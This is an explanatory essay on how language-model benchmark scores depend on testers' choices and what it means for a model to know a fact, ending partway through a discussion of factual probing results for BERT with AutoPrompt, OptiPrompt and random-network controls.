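# What language models know and what standard prompts reveal: hidden capability and the limits of benchmark scores

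## How a language model is tested

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and in learning to predict that writing it picks up grammar, facts, some arithmetic and much else. Nobody can directly list what it has learned, so developers, governments and researchers ask it questions and count the right answers. They usually use a benchmark. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a benchmark as a selected set of questions and answers that serves as an objective measure of performance.

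Kearns also observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the model's capabilities. This is convenient, but it hides the dozen decisions the tester made to produce the score. A tester who decides differently can get a different score from the same model.

### From probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it predicts the next one by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It repeats this to build a completion one token at a time (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and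 0.08 to "that".

To get an answer from those four numbers, someone has to choose a rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the toy model always continues with "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" turns up in about a third of runs.

Most testers who sample also set a temperature, written τ, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The model first computes a raw score u for each token, and the probability of token i is then

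p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. In the toy case a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 nearly levels the four words, at 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why testers write "temperature 0" when they mean greedy.

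Greedy decoding should in principle give the same output every time, but in practice it may not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

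The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on new data, such as instructions paired with good responses, and changes some or all of its weights. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Giving the model different input text does not change its weights.

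### One question from start to finish

MMLU is a widely used benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Jurafsky and Martin print a complete test prompt for one of its computer science questions, which shows most of the decisions a tester has to make.

A prompt is all the text that the model receives before it answers. This one opens with a one-line instruction that introduces multiple-choice questions about high school computer science. Two solved examples, called demonstrations, follow. One is about shifting the bits of a number in Python, and the other is about which of four functions grows fastest. Each has four lettered options, followed by a line with the right letter. The real question, which comes last, is what Python 3 outputs for "a" + "ab". The options are (A) an error, (B) aab, (C) ab and (D) a ab. The right answer is B, because the plus sign joins two strings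 end to end. The prompt ends with "Answer:" so that a letter is the natural next token.

A prompt with several demonstrations is few-shot (this one is two-shot), and a prompt with none is zero-shot. The tester picks the number of demonstrations, the examples and their order. Both demonstrations here have C as their answer, but another tester might have picked a pair with different letters. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of how models handle individual characters, runs every task with zero, one and four demonstrations, so its results don't depend on a single choice of number.

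The tester also decides whether the model may work through the problem before choosing a letter. Thinking is the text that a model generates before its final answer. A tester can request it in the prompt, and researchers call the result a chain of thought. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) does this with a small edit to its plain template, replacing "Answer:" after the question with "Let's think step by step." Developers can also train a model to think without being asked. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute large recent gains on complex mathematics, programming and science tasks to models that use more computing power for intermediate steps.

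Thinking takes up tokens, and the tester sets the limit. The limits in current use are far apart:

- *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) allows 512 tokens of output.
- *SyntaxBench* allows 2,048 without thinking and 8,192 with it.
- *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) allows as many as the model's architecture can hold, so that the model stops only when it has finished.

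If a model reaches the limit partway through its reasoning, it gives no answer, and the tester normally marks this as wrong.

Tools can change what a test item measures. If the tester connects the model to a Python interpreter, the model can run "a" + "ab" and copy the result. The item then tests whether the model can use an interpreter rather than whether it knows what the plus sign does to strings. The software that supplies such tools and passes text to and from the model is called a scaffold.

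The model then generates its answer using the sampling rule the tester has chosen. The rule can differ between models. For example, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers* samples at temperature 0.6 from models trained to reason at length and uses greedy decoding for the rest.

Suppose the output is "The plus sign joins the two strings, so the output is aab." A person can see that this is right, but benchmarks run to thousands of items and a program usually marks them, so the tester needs a rule for determining the model's answer. The tester can skip generation and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D straight after "Answer:", or use a search pattern to extract the answer from the generated text. For GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, *Brevity Constraints* extracts the number that follows "answer is", "equals" or an equals sign. The pattern as printed doesn't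 allow for commas, so it would extract 1 from "the answer is 1,200".

The tester then grades the model's responses. For MMLU, the grader only has to compare a letter with the answer key. The research group Epoch AI runs its own tests of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, and requires each response to include the word "Answer:" followed by a letter. A response without this gets no points, even if what it says is true. For programming tasks, the grader runs the model's code against a set of checks. For free-text answers, testers often use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of that model also affects the score.

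Finally, the tester averages over items, and usually over repeated runs, since sampling makes each run a little different. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. The average needs a baseline, such as the 25% that uniform random guessing scores on four-option questions (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*).

### What a score belongs to

Testers disagree on these choices even for a benchmark as simple as GPQA Diamond, which has fixed questions and answer options. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the default settings in four public code libraries that run it.

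| Library | Requests step-by-step work | Requested form of the answer | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness (one of several templates) | yes | none stated | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | yes | last line "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | no | a letter | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | no | last line "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |

All four produce a number called a "GPQA Diamond score". How much the differences matter varies with the model and the benchmark, but every score is the result of a model combined with a particular prompt, sampling rule, thinking budget, set of tools and grader. Careful tables have started to reflect this. Ho and colleagues, for example, list "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)" and "GPT-5-high", where the second part of each name shows how much thinking the tester allowed.

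Many testers use a model through an outside provider that runs it on its own machines, sometimes with the model's weights rounded off to save memory or with a shorter limit on input. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and advises testers to record which provider they used.

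In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for such testing as "only beginning to emerge". Its guide calls the full set of choices a tester makes, including the prompt and settings, the evaluation protocol, and acknowledges that no single protocol suits every purpose. A tester who wants to know whether a certain prompt works better for one model than for another should hold the prompt and settings constant. A tester who wants to find out what a model can do at its best has to adjust them to the model, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Researchers call this elicitation, a term for any effort to get a model to show an ability it already has. Most published scores mix the two aims to some degree.

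### Many attempts at one question

Allowing a model more attempts can turn a failure into a success, even when the model and the prompt stay the same.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly in 2% of samples, its pass@1 on that question is 2%. The probability that 100 independent samples are all wrong is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so its pass@100 is about 87%.

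Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the metric in its present form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, to score a model that writes short programs. Their benchmark has 164 hand-written problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks. One problem they print has a success rate of 0.005 per sample, so by the same arithmetic, at least one of 100 samples would be correct about 39% of the time.

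In real tests nobody knows the true success rate, and putting an estimate into the formula gives figures that are too low on average. The reason is that the curve flattens as it rises. If the true rate is 2% and the tester's estimate comes out at 4%, the formula gives 98% where it should give 87%, an error of 11 points. If the estimate comes out at zero, the formula gives zero, and the error is 87 points. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing more samples than they need. They draw n samples, count the number c that are correct, and compute

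pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. They then average the result over all the problems.

Pass@k is useful only if the attempts differ, so under greedy decoding 100 attempts are no better than one. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Automatic checks do this for programs, but a user with a medical question and 100 conflicting replies has no such check. On multiple-choice questions, the metric quickly becomes useless as k grows, because random guessing among four options gives the right answer at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

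### Two inferences from a score

People tend to read a score as either a lower bound or an upper bound on a model's knowledge or ability. The true extent of that knowledge or ability cannot fall below a lower bound or exceed an upper bound. Testers also use "upper bound" in a different sense, for the best result they can get from a model by adjusting the prompt and settings. That result is only the best found so far, and someone may still find conditions that produce a better one.

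The first inference is that a model knows at least as much as its score shows. When it answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly, the reader concludes that it knows at least that much, reasoning that bad prompts and strict graders can hide knowledge but can hardly create it. The second inference is drawn from wrong answers. When a model gets a question wrong, perhaps many times and under several prompts, the reader concludes that it knows no more than it has shown.

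## What it means to say a model knows a fact

Both inferences compare a score with what a model knows, so checking them requires a definition of "knows." Researchers have not settled on one. The rival definitions are easiest to compare on a simple fact, that Paris is the capital of France. Current models have no trouble with it, so some of the models below are imaginary.

### Four definitions

Under the one-prompt definition, the simplest, a model knows a fact if it correctly answers a single question about it. For example, a model knows the capital of France if it answers "Paris" when asked "What is the capital of France?" *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes this definition as the most common. However, rewording the question may reverse the conclusion about whether the same model knows the fact.

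Under the any-prompt definition, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly for at least one of the many equivalent wordings of a prompt. For example, a model that answers a direct question about France's capital incorrectly but completes "France's capital city is called" with "Paris" knows, by this definition, that Paris is the capital.

Under the every-prompt definition, a model knows a fact only if it answers every equivalent prompt correctly, including the reversed question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses four questions for each fact. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, two would have "Paris" as the answer, and two would be reversed, as in "Paris is the capital of which country?" The paper collects eight responses to each question and counts the fact as known only if, for all four questions, more than half of the responses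 that can be marked right or wrong are right. Four questions are a small sample of the equivalent prompts, which nobody could test in full. The paper uses a weaker standard for whether a fact is encoded, meaning stored in the model. One success in a context like the model's training text is enough.

Under the ranking definition in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a model knows a fact perfectly if, for every phrasing of the question, every correct answer ("Paris", "the city of Paris") scores higher than every plausible wrong one ("London", "New York"). The model doesn't have to produce an answer. The scores can come from its output probabilities or from its internal states, so a model can know a fact by one scoring method and not by another.

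Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, combine the any-prompt and every-prompt definitions into a three-way division. Let q be a wording of the question, a an accepted answer, and P(a | q) the probability that the model gives that answer to that wording. The tester sets a threshold ε, which must be above 0.5 and at most 1. A fact is then

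- prompt-agnostic if P(a | q) > ε for every q and every a,
- unanswerable if P(a | q) < ε for every q and every a,
- prompt-sensitive in all other cases.

Prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive facts lie inside what Yin and colleagues call the model's knowledge boundary, and unanswerable ones lie outside it.

The threshold is strict. In the earlier four-word example, greedy decoding always produces "all", but that word's probability is only 0.44, which is too low for any permitted ε. The formula for prompt-agnostic facts also can't be taken quite literally, because "Paris" and "The city of Paris" are alternative ways to begin a reply and can't both have a probability above one half. The sensible reading is that the model answers correctly in some accepted form under every wording, which matches the definition that Yin and colleagues give in words.

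The unanswerable class combines models that answer "Lyon" under every wording with models that name a different city each time. *KScope* (2025) separates them by which of the possible answers a model favours. If it favours only one, its knowledge is consistent, and either correct or wrong. If it favours several but not all, its knowledge is conflicting, and counts as correct if the right answer is among them and wrong otherwise. If it favours no answer over the others, its knowledge is absent. The model that always says "Lyon" has consistent wrong knowledge, so a user who checks it by rephrasing the question will be misled.

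### One model, several verdicts

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) treated consistency across paraphrases as a separate criterion. They collected 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its first broadcaster. A model might be given "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". Models often fill such blanks with words that fit the sentence but don't name a possible answer, such as "tv", so the researchers limited the choices to answers that occur for that relation.

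BERT-large, an early language model from Google, got 48.1% of facts right with one standard wording, 65.7% with at least one wording, and 29.5% with every wording. These figures are averages over relations, and the test had no reversed questions. A researcher who counts a fact as known if any wording works could correctly report that the model knows about two thirds of the facts, while one who requires every wording to work could correctly report that it knows less than a third.

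The same experiment shows why consistency alone is not knowledge. Elazar and colleagues measure consistency by how often two paraphrases get the same answer, right or wrong. BERT-large scored 61.1%, while a trivial program that always gives the most common answer for each relation scored 100%. That program was right on 23.1% of facts, and it was right on them under every wording. For example, a program that answers "Paris" to every question about capitals would appear to know the capital of France however the question was worded.

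Four harder cases divide the definitions further.

| The model | One prompt | Any prompt | Every prompt | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names a random city each time | occasionally knows | knows more often as wordings increase | almost never knows | doesn't know |
| is right in one wording out of ten | depends on the wording | knows | doesn't know | depends on the scoring method |
| picks Paris from a list but can't produce it | knows only if the prompt has a list | knows only if lists count as wordings | doesn't know | may know |
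| is right only after thinking | knows only if thinking is allowed | knows only if thinking is allowed | knows only if thinking is allowed | may not know if scored without thinking |

A model that guesses at random among 20 cities has a 5% chance of saying "Paris" on one try, but about a 40% chance of saying it at least once over ten wordings. A probability threshold above one half excludes this model, because no wording raises its probability of "Paris" above 5%.

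A threshold doesn't completely remove the problem, since a tester who searches hard for a good prompt may find one that creates the answer. Yin and colleagues checked for this with a set of false statements. Llama 2 produced the false answer in 1.3% of cases with one random wording, 3.3% when any available paraphrase could count, and 3.4% when an algorithm searched for the best prompt. The same search succeeded on 71% of true facts in one of their datasets, so the error is small here, but it grows as testers search harder.

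Suppose a model answers a question correctly in only one wording out of ten. If knowing a fact means ranking the right answer above wrong ones, whether this model knows the fact depends on where the scores come from. When a model wrongly answers "Lyon" instead of "Paris", its output probabilities usually rank Lyon higher too, but scores taken from its internal states may still rank Paris higher.

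Recognition tests have a different problem. A model that picks Paris from four options may have guessed, and one that agrees that Paris is the capital of France may agree with everything. When Yin and colleagues asked true-or-false questions, Llama 2 accepted 44% of true facts under at least one wording, but it also accepted 36% of false statements. Calderon and colleagues also write multiple-choice versions of their questions, but don't count them when deciding whether a model knows a fact. Excluding them seems right for predicting what a user will get from an open question, but it is too strict for finding out whether training left any trace of the fact.

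A model that answers only after thinking may have recalled the fact slowly, or it may have inferred it from other facts. For example, it could infer that Paris is the capital of France because the president's official residence is there. Calderon and colleagues therefore test encoding with thinking turned off, and knowing with thinking both on and off. The difference between recall and inference matters little to someone who only needs the right answer.

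Two researchers could agree about every output of these models and still disagree about how much the models know. More experiments wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about how to define knowledge.

### Philosophers' definitions

Philosophers have debated the definition of knowledge for much longer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five of their definitions into conditions on language models. The paper counts a model as believing a statement if its confidence in the statement is high relative to the alternatives.

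- Under the true-belief definition, the statement is true, and the model believes it along with everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it.
- Under the justification definition, the statement is true, the model believes it, and there is some rationale for the belief.
- Under the virtue definition, the belief is true and comes about only through aiming at the truth.
- Under the predictive definition, the belief probably leads to other true beliefs on relevant matters.
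- On a view that treats knowledge as basic and unanalysable, the statement is in the model's "knowledge bank", whatever that turns out to be.

The first three all exclude lucky guesses, because a guess is not a belief, because it has no justification, or because it is right by accident.

Fierro and colleagues tried several of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, with the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, the model does not meet the true-belief definition. It does meet the justification definition, because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation of why the platypus is a mammal, and the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true. This is only one short exchange, but none of the four definitions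 in use among AI researchers would have caught the contradiction, because rewording a question doesn't test what else follows from the answer.

Their survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, suggests that the choice of definition matters in practice. 52% of the computer scientists agreed with the true-belief definition, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no, compared with 11% and 54% of the philosophers. The groups are too small for these percentages to be precise, and the survey's description of true belief left out the requirement about consequences.

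### Competence and performance

Many researchers who think that models know more than they show rely on a distinction from linguistics. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in real situations. The sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit escaped" follows the rules of English, but hardly anyone understands it on first hearing. The usual explanation is that listeners know the rules but run out of working memory.

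Cognitive scientists apply the distinction between competence and performance well beyond language. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". It also quotes the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who observe that people who evaluate models often blur the distinction by taking a good score as proof of competence and a bad score as proof of its absence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a single test cannot establish either that a model has a competence or that it lacks one.

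Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence without presupposing a humanlike mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe three ways a competent model can fail.

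A task may require an ability unrelated to the competence it is meant to test. Hu and Frank, whose study Millière and Rathkopf discuss, tested whether models track grammar. They asked models which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, and they also compared the probabilities the models assign to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because the question also requires a model to judge grammar explicitly.

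A model may also have too little computation available when it answers. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the tester likes. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights and the same sentence, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

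Finally, one mechanism may interfere with another. Small networks trained on clock-style addition can develop a general method while they still hold memorised answers to particular sums. This memorisation worsens their results on new sums until further training removes the memorised answers.

A generous tester could explain away any failure by blaming it on an irrelevant demand. Millière and Rathkopf answer that a failure is irrelevant to the competence if its cause lies outside the parts of the model that produce its successes. This criterion is reasonable, but applying it requires looking inside the model, which most testers can't do.

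### What it is to have a capability

The same choice between "any", "every" and something in between comes up when researchers define capabilities rather than knowledge of facts.

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in terms of trying: a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Some now adapt this to models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries, meaning whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. Trying in this sense requires no intention. A tester checks for it by changing the input. If the model is adding, then replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 34 should change the output, and replacing "plus" with "the sum of" should not. A program that answers "Paris" to all questions about capitals passes when the tester only changes the wording, but it fails this test because it still answers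 "Paris" when the tester replaces France with Spain.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present if a model's mean score over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. It also calls a capability latent if prompting or a change to the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training. These definitions fit together awkwardly because a capability that appears only under one unusual prompt is latent but barely moves the average. Whether it counts as present therefore depends on how often that prompt appears in the test.

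*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sets the strictest condition by requiring success across a whole family of problems as they become more complex. Even strong models fail it on a family of elementary ordering problems, although they do reasonably well within a limited range of complexity. The paper cites Chomsky but uses his distinction between competence and performance for nearly the opposite purpose. Linguists used it to argue that people who lose track of deeply nested sentences still know the grammar, but those people would fail a test that required success at every depth.

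### Can a competence stay hidden?

Some linguists doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. People handle nested sentences better when they have more time or can write things down. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to expect the same of current models, so their competence is no different from their performance. There is some evidence against this for nested sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, an earlier comparison had found that people beat models on such sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. This doesn't quite answer the argument, because examples are not extra time or memory. The glow-stick case comes closer,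 because extra computation alone turned a failure into a success.

A blunter objection is that a competence that never shows in performance explains nothing. If a model never outputs "Paris", claiming that it knows the answer seems to add nothing.

One reply is to treat competence as a hypothesis that needs evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a failure counts against a competence unless something else explains the failure at least as well. Its example is a model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry". The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters, so the error is more a problem of input than of counting. If this explanation is right, the model should do better when it receives the letters one by one, which a tester can check.

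In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) bases a reply on what happens inside the model, using the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge. This lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A database with the entry "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge. A system merely conforms to a rule if only its outputs match it, and the same outputs can match several rules. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might be using the ears or the pupils. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some internal structure corresponds to the rule and causes the outputs.

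Researchers can test for such a structure by changing it. In an experiment that Budding discusses, Meng and colleagues edited a model's internal association so that it linked the Eiffel Tower to Berlin instead of Paris. The model then answered related prompts as if the tower were in Berlin, and mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. The stored association helps explain the model's answers, because editing it changed answers that nobody had edited directly. However, Budding calls the evidence for tacit knowledge in language models preliminary, and the model already expressed this fact before the edit.

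The objection is strongest against facts that a model never expresses. Gekhman and colleagues report cases where a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples, even though its internal states ranked that answer first. Millière and Rathkopf caution that the information researchers can read out of a network sometimes contributes little to what the network does. Such knowledge would satisfy the ranking definition without explaining any of the model's answers.

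## The argument that a test score is a lower bound on knowledge

The inference that a model knows at least as much as its score shows depends on an argument with two premises:

1. If a model answers a question about a fact correctly, it has stored that fact.
2. If a model answers incorrectly under one prompt, it may still have stored the fact, because another prompt might have produced the right answer.

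If both are true, the model knows at least what it got right.

Researchers have mostly defended the second premise, which is true but only explains why a model might know more than its score. The first premise makes the score a lower bound, because nothing else rules out that the model knows less. Under the any-prompt definition of knowledge, the first premise is true by definition, but a program that answers "Paris" to everything then counts as knowing the capital of France. If knowing means having stored the fact, the first premise is an empirical claim that can be false.

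### An analogy with databases

The argument comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), in which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues studied whether a language model could serve as a database of facts. Such a database records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Dante, born-in, Florence). Their test, LAMA, turns these records into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". By their definition, a model knows a fact if it fills in the blank correctly.

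The part of LAMA that most later work uses has 34,039 facts covering 41 relations, taken from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each relation has one hand-written template, in which only the subject's name changes. Every answer is a single token, and the model chooses among about 21,000 candidates.

BERT-base, the smaller version of Google's BERT, got 31.1% right on average across the relations. It scored 68.0% on capital cities, where each place has one correct answer, and 24.7% on relations such as shared borders, where each place can have several.

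Petroni and colleagues noticed that some relations had better and worse templates than the ones they had written, and they concluded that they were measuring a lower bound on what the model knew. They compared the model to a database that files employment under "works-for". A user who queries it for "is-working-for" gets nothing, and the database scores zero even though it contains the facts.

This supports the second premise, but the analogy fails for the first. A database with no entry for Dante's birthplace returns nothing, but BERT always fills in the blank, and some of its answers will be right by luck. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences. They also reported that a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%. Such a program would get about seven tenths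 of BERT-base's score with no information about Dante or any other subject.

### Raising the bound

If a score is a lower bound, better prompts should raise it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to do this in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They argued that a model that learned Barack Obama's birthplace from a sentence beginning "The birth place of Barack Obama is" may fail on "Barack Obama was born in ___" because the wording is unfamiliar.

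They produced new prompts in two ways. The first was to mine them from Wikipedia. They took pairs of subjects and objects that stand in a given relation, found sentences containing both names, and kept the words in between. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "x was born in y". This fails when the words that express the relation come before both names, as in "The capital of France is Paris", so they also used a grammatical parser to find the shortest chain of words linking the names, which gives "capital of x is y". Mining is noisy because a sentence can mention two names without stating the relation between them.

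The second way was back-translation, in which a translation program turned a prompt into seven German versions and each of those into seven English ones. For example, "x shares a border with y" might come back as "x adjoins y". The researchers ranked the 49 results by round-trip probability, which is the probability of the German version given the original prompt times the probability of the new English version given the German.

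They kept up to 40 prompts per relation and scored each on a set of Wikidata facts that did not overlap with LAMA. Then they either used the best prompt alone or combined several. The simplest combination averages the log probability of an answer across prompts. A more elaborate one learns a weight for each prompt from the same set of facts.

Their example is DirectX, a set of programming tools from Microsoft. The table gives BERT's probabilities, converted from the logarithms that they print.

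| Prompt | Source | Top answer | Probability of "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | hand-written | Intel (35%) | 11.0% |
| ___ released the DirectX | mined | Microsoft | 17.0% |
| DirectX is created by ___ | paraphrased | Microsoft | 10.8% |

A tester who used only the hand-written prompt would conclude that BERT doesn't know who makes DirectX. Microsoft's log probabilities under the three prompts are −2.21, −1.77 and −2.23, which average −2.07. Intel's are −1.06 under the first prompt and −2.30 under the third. Intel isn't among the top five answers under the second prompt, so its value there is at most −3.19, the value of the fifth answer, and its average is at most −2.18. Microsoft therefore has the higher average, and combining the prompts gives the correct answer.

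With the paraphrase, however, the probability BERT gave Microsoft fell slightly, from 11.0% to 10.8%. The answer changed only because Intel's probability dropped from 35% to 10%. A prompt can therefore turn a wrong answer into a right one by making the wrong one less likely, without bringing out any more knowledge of the fact.

The results for BERT-base seem to get steadily closer to measuring what it knows. The middle column below shows the usual score. Jiang and colleagues also computed the stricter score in the right-hand column, which gives every distinct answer within a relation the same weight. They added it because some answers are very common. For instance, more than half of the people in the native-language relation speak French.

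| Method | Usual score | Distinct answers weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 22.0% | 2.2% |
| Hand-written prompts | 31.1% | 22.8% |
| Best single prompts | 34.1% | 22.8% |
| Best weighted combination | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Right under any one of the prompts | 52.6% | 38.0% |

Jiang and colleagues described the rise from 31.1% to 39.6% as a tighter lower bound, and some of it surely is. The hand-written template for citizenship, "x is y citizen", scores zero because it leads BERT to answer with an adjective such as "Danish" where the answer key has the name of a country. "x is a citizen of y" scores 41.5%, and BERT can't have learned where people are citizens from the added words "a" and "of".

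But the best single prompts add three points in the middle column and nothing in the right-hand one, which suggests that they mainly help with common answers. For BERT-large, the gains in the same columns are 7.1 and 2.4 points. One of the three most heavily weighted prompts for religion is "y tirthankara x". A tirthankara is a Jain spiritual teacher, so this prompt is more a strong hint about one answer than a question about someone's religion.

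### Prompts that no person would write

The next two methods no longer required prompts to be good English. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) put five or seven filler tokens between the subject and the blank and used an algorithm to choose them. For each token position, the algorithm uses the model's gradients (estimates of how a small change in the input would change the output) to list the replacements most likely to raise the probability of the right answers on a batch of training facts. It tries those replacements on the model, keeps the best, and repeats. For facts about which position an athlete plays, it chose "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive".

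AutoPrompt reached 43.3% on LAMA. Shin and colleagues presented prompting as safer than a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal states. A probe has its own weights, so it might learn the answers rather than find them in the model. A prompt adds no weights, so they considered its score a lower bound on the model's knowledge. They recognized that a prompt could still inflate the score by containing common answers, so they banned proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data.

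Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went further with a method called OptiPrompt. A model converts each input token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base. OptiPrompt adjusts these numbers directly instead of choosing tokens, and leaves the model's weights fixed. It used 800 facts per relation for training and another 200 for checking progress. Its best version scored 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt on the same vocabulary.

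The original argument implied that BERT-base now knew at least 48.6% of the facts, about half again as many as in 2019, but Zhong and colleagues doubted this. The training facts never overlapped with the test facts, and researchers had assumed that this was enough protection, since learning that Dante was born in Florence doesn't reveal where John Donne was born. But tuning a prompt on the training facts might have added information to it that helps with new facts, in which case part of the score would come from the prompt and not from BERT.

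How much information a prompt could carry depends on how it was made. Choosing one of 40 ready-made prompts conveys about as much as five or six answers to yes-or-no questions. Choosing five tokens from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 conveys about as much as 74 such answers. Five OptiPrompt vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers, which is ample to encode a few rules about which answers go with which names.

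### Facts without a model that knows them

Zhong and colleagues first checked whether the training facts contain anything worth learning. They fitted two simple programs that involve no language model at all. One gives the commonest answer in the training facts for each relation, and it got 17.3% of LAMA right. (This is below the 22.0% quoted earlier because that program took its answers from the test itself.)

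The other is a naive Bayes classifier, which also looks at the words in the subject's name. It gives each possible answer o the score

P(o) × P(w₁ | o) × P(w₂ | o) × …,

where P(o) is the answer's share of the training facts and P(w | o) is how often the word w turns up in the names of subjects with that answer. It then picks the answer with the highest score. It got 24.6% right overall and 62.0% on manufacturers. Having seen other Chevrolets in training, it answers "Chevrolet" for the Chevrolet Impala. It got 59.6% on which organisation a body belongs to, largely because anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

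The researchers ran a second control to test whether prompts can exploit patterns in the training data. They replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and tuned prompts for it exactly as before. This network has no knowledge from pretraining, so any fact it gets right must come from the tuning. The comparison uses a slightly smaller set of facts, so the real model's scores differ a little from those above.

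| Method | Real BERT-base | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 30.6% | not tested |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 51.9% | 19.8% |

OptiPrompt produced the correct answer for about a fifth of the facts tested on a network that contained no facts. In nearly all of these cases, it had learned to produce the most common answer, such as Antarctica for the continent relation, where 72% of the answers are Antarctica. It did slightly more for the languages people speak, sorting some subjects into English and French speakers.

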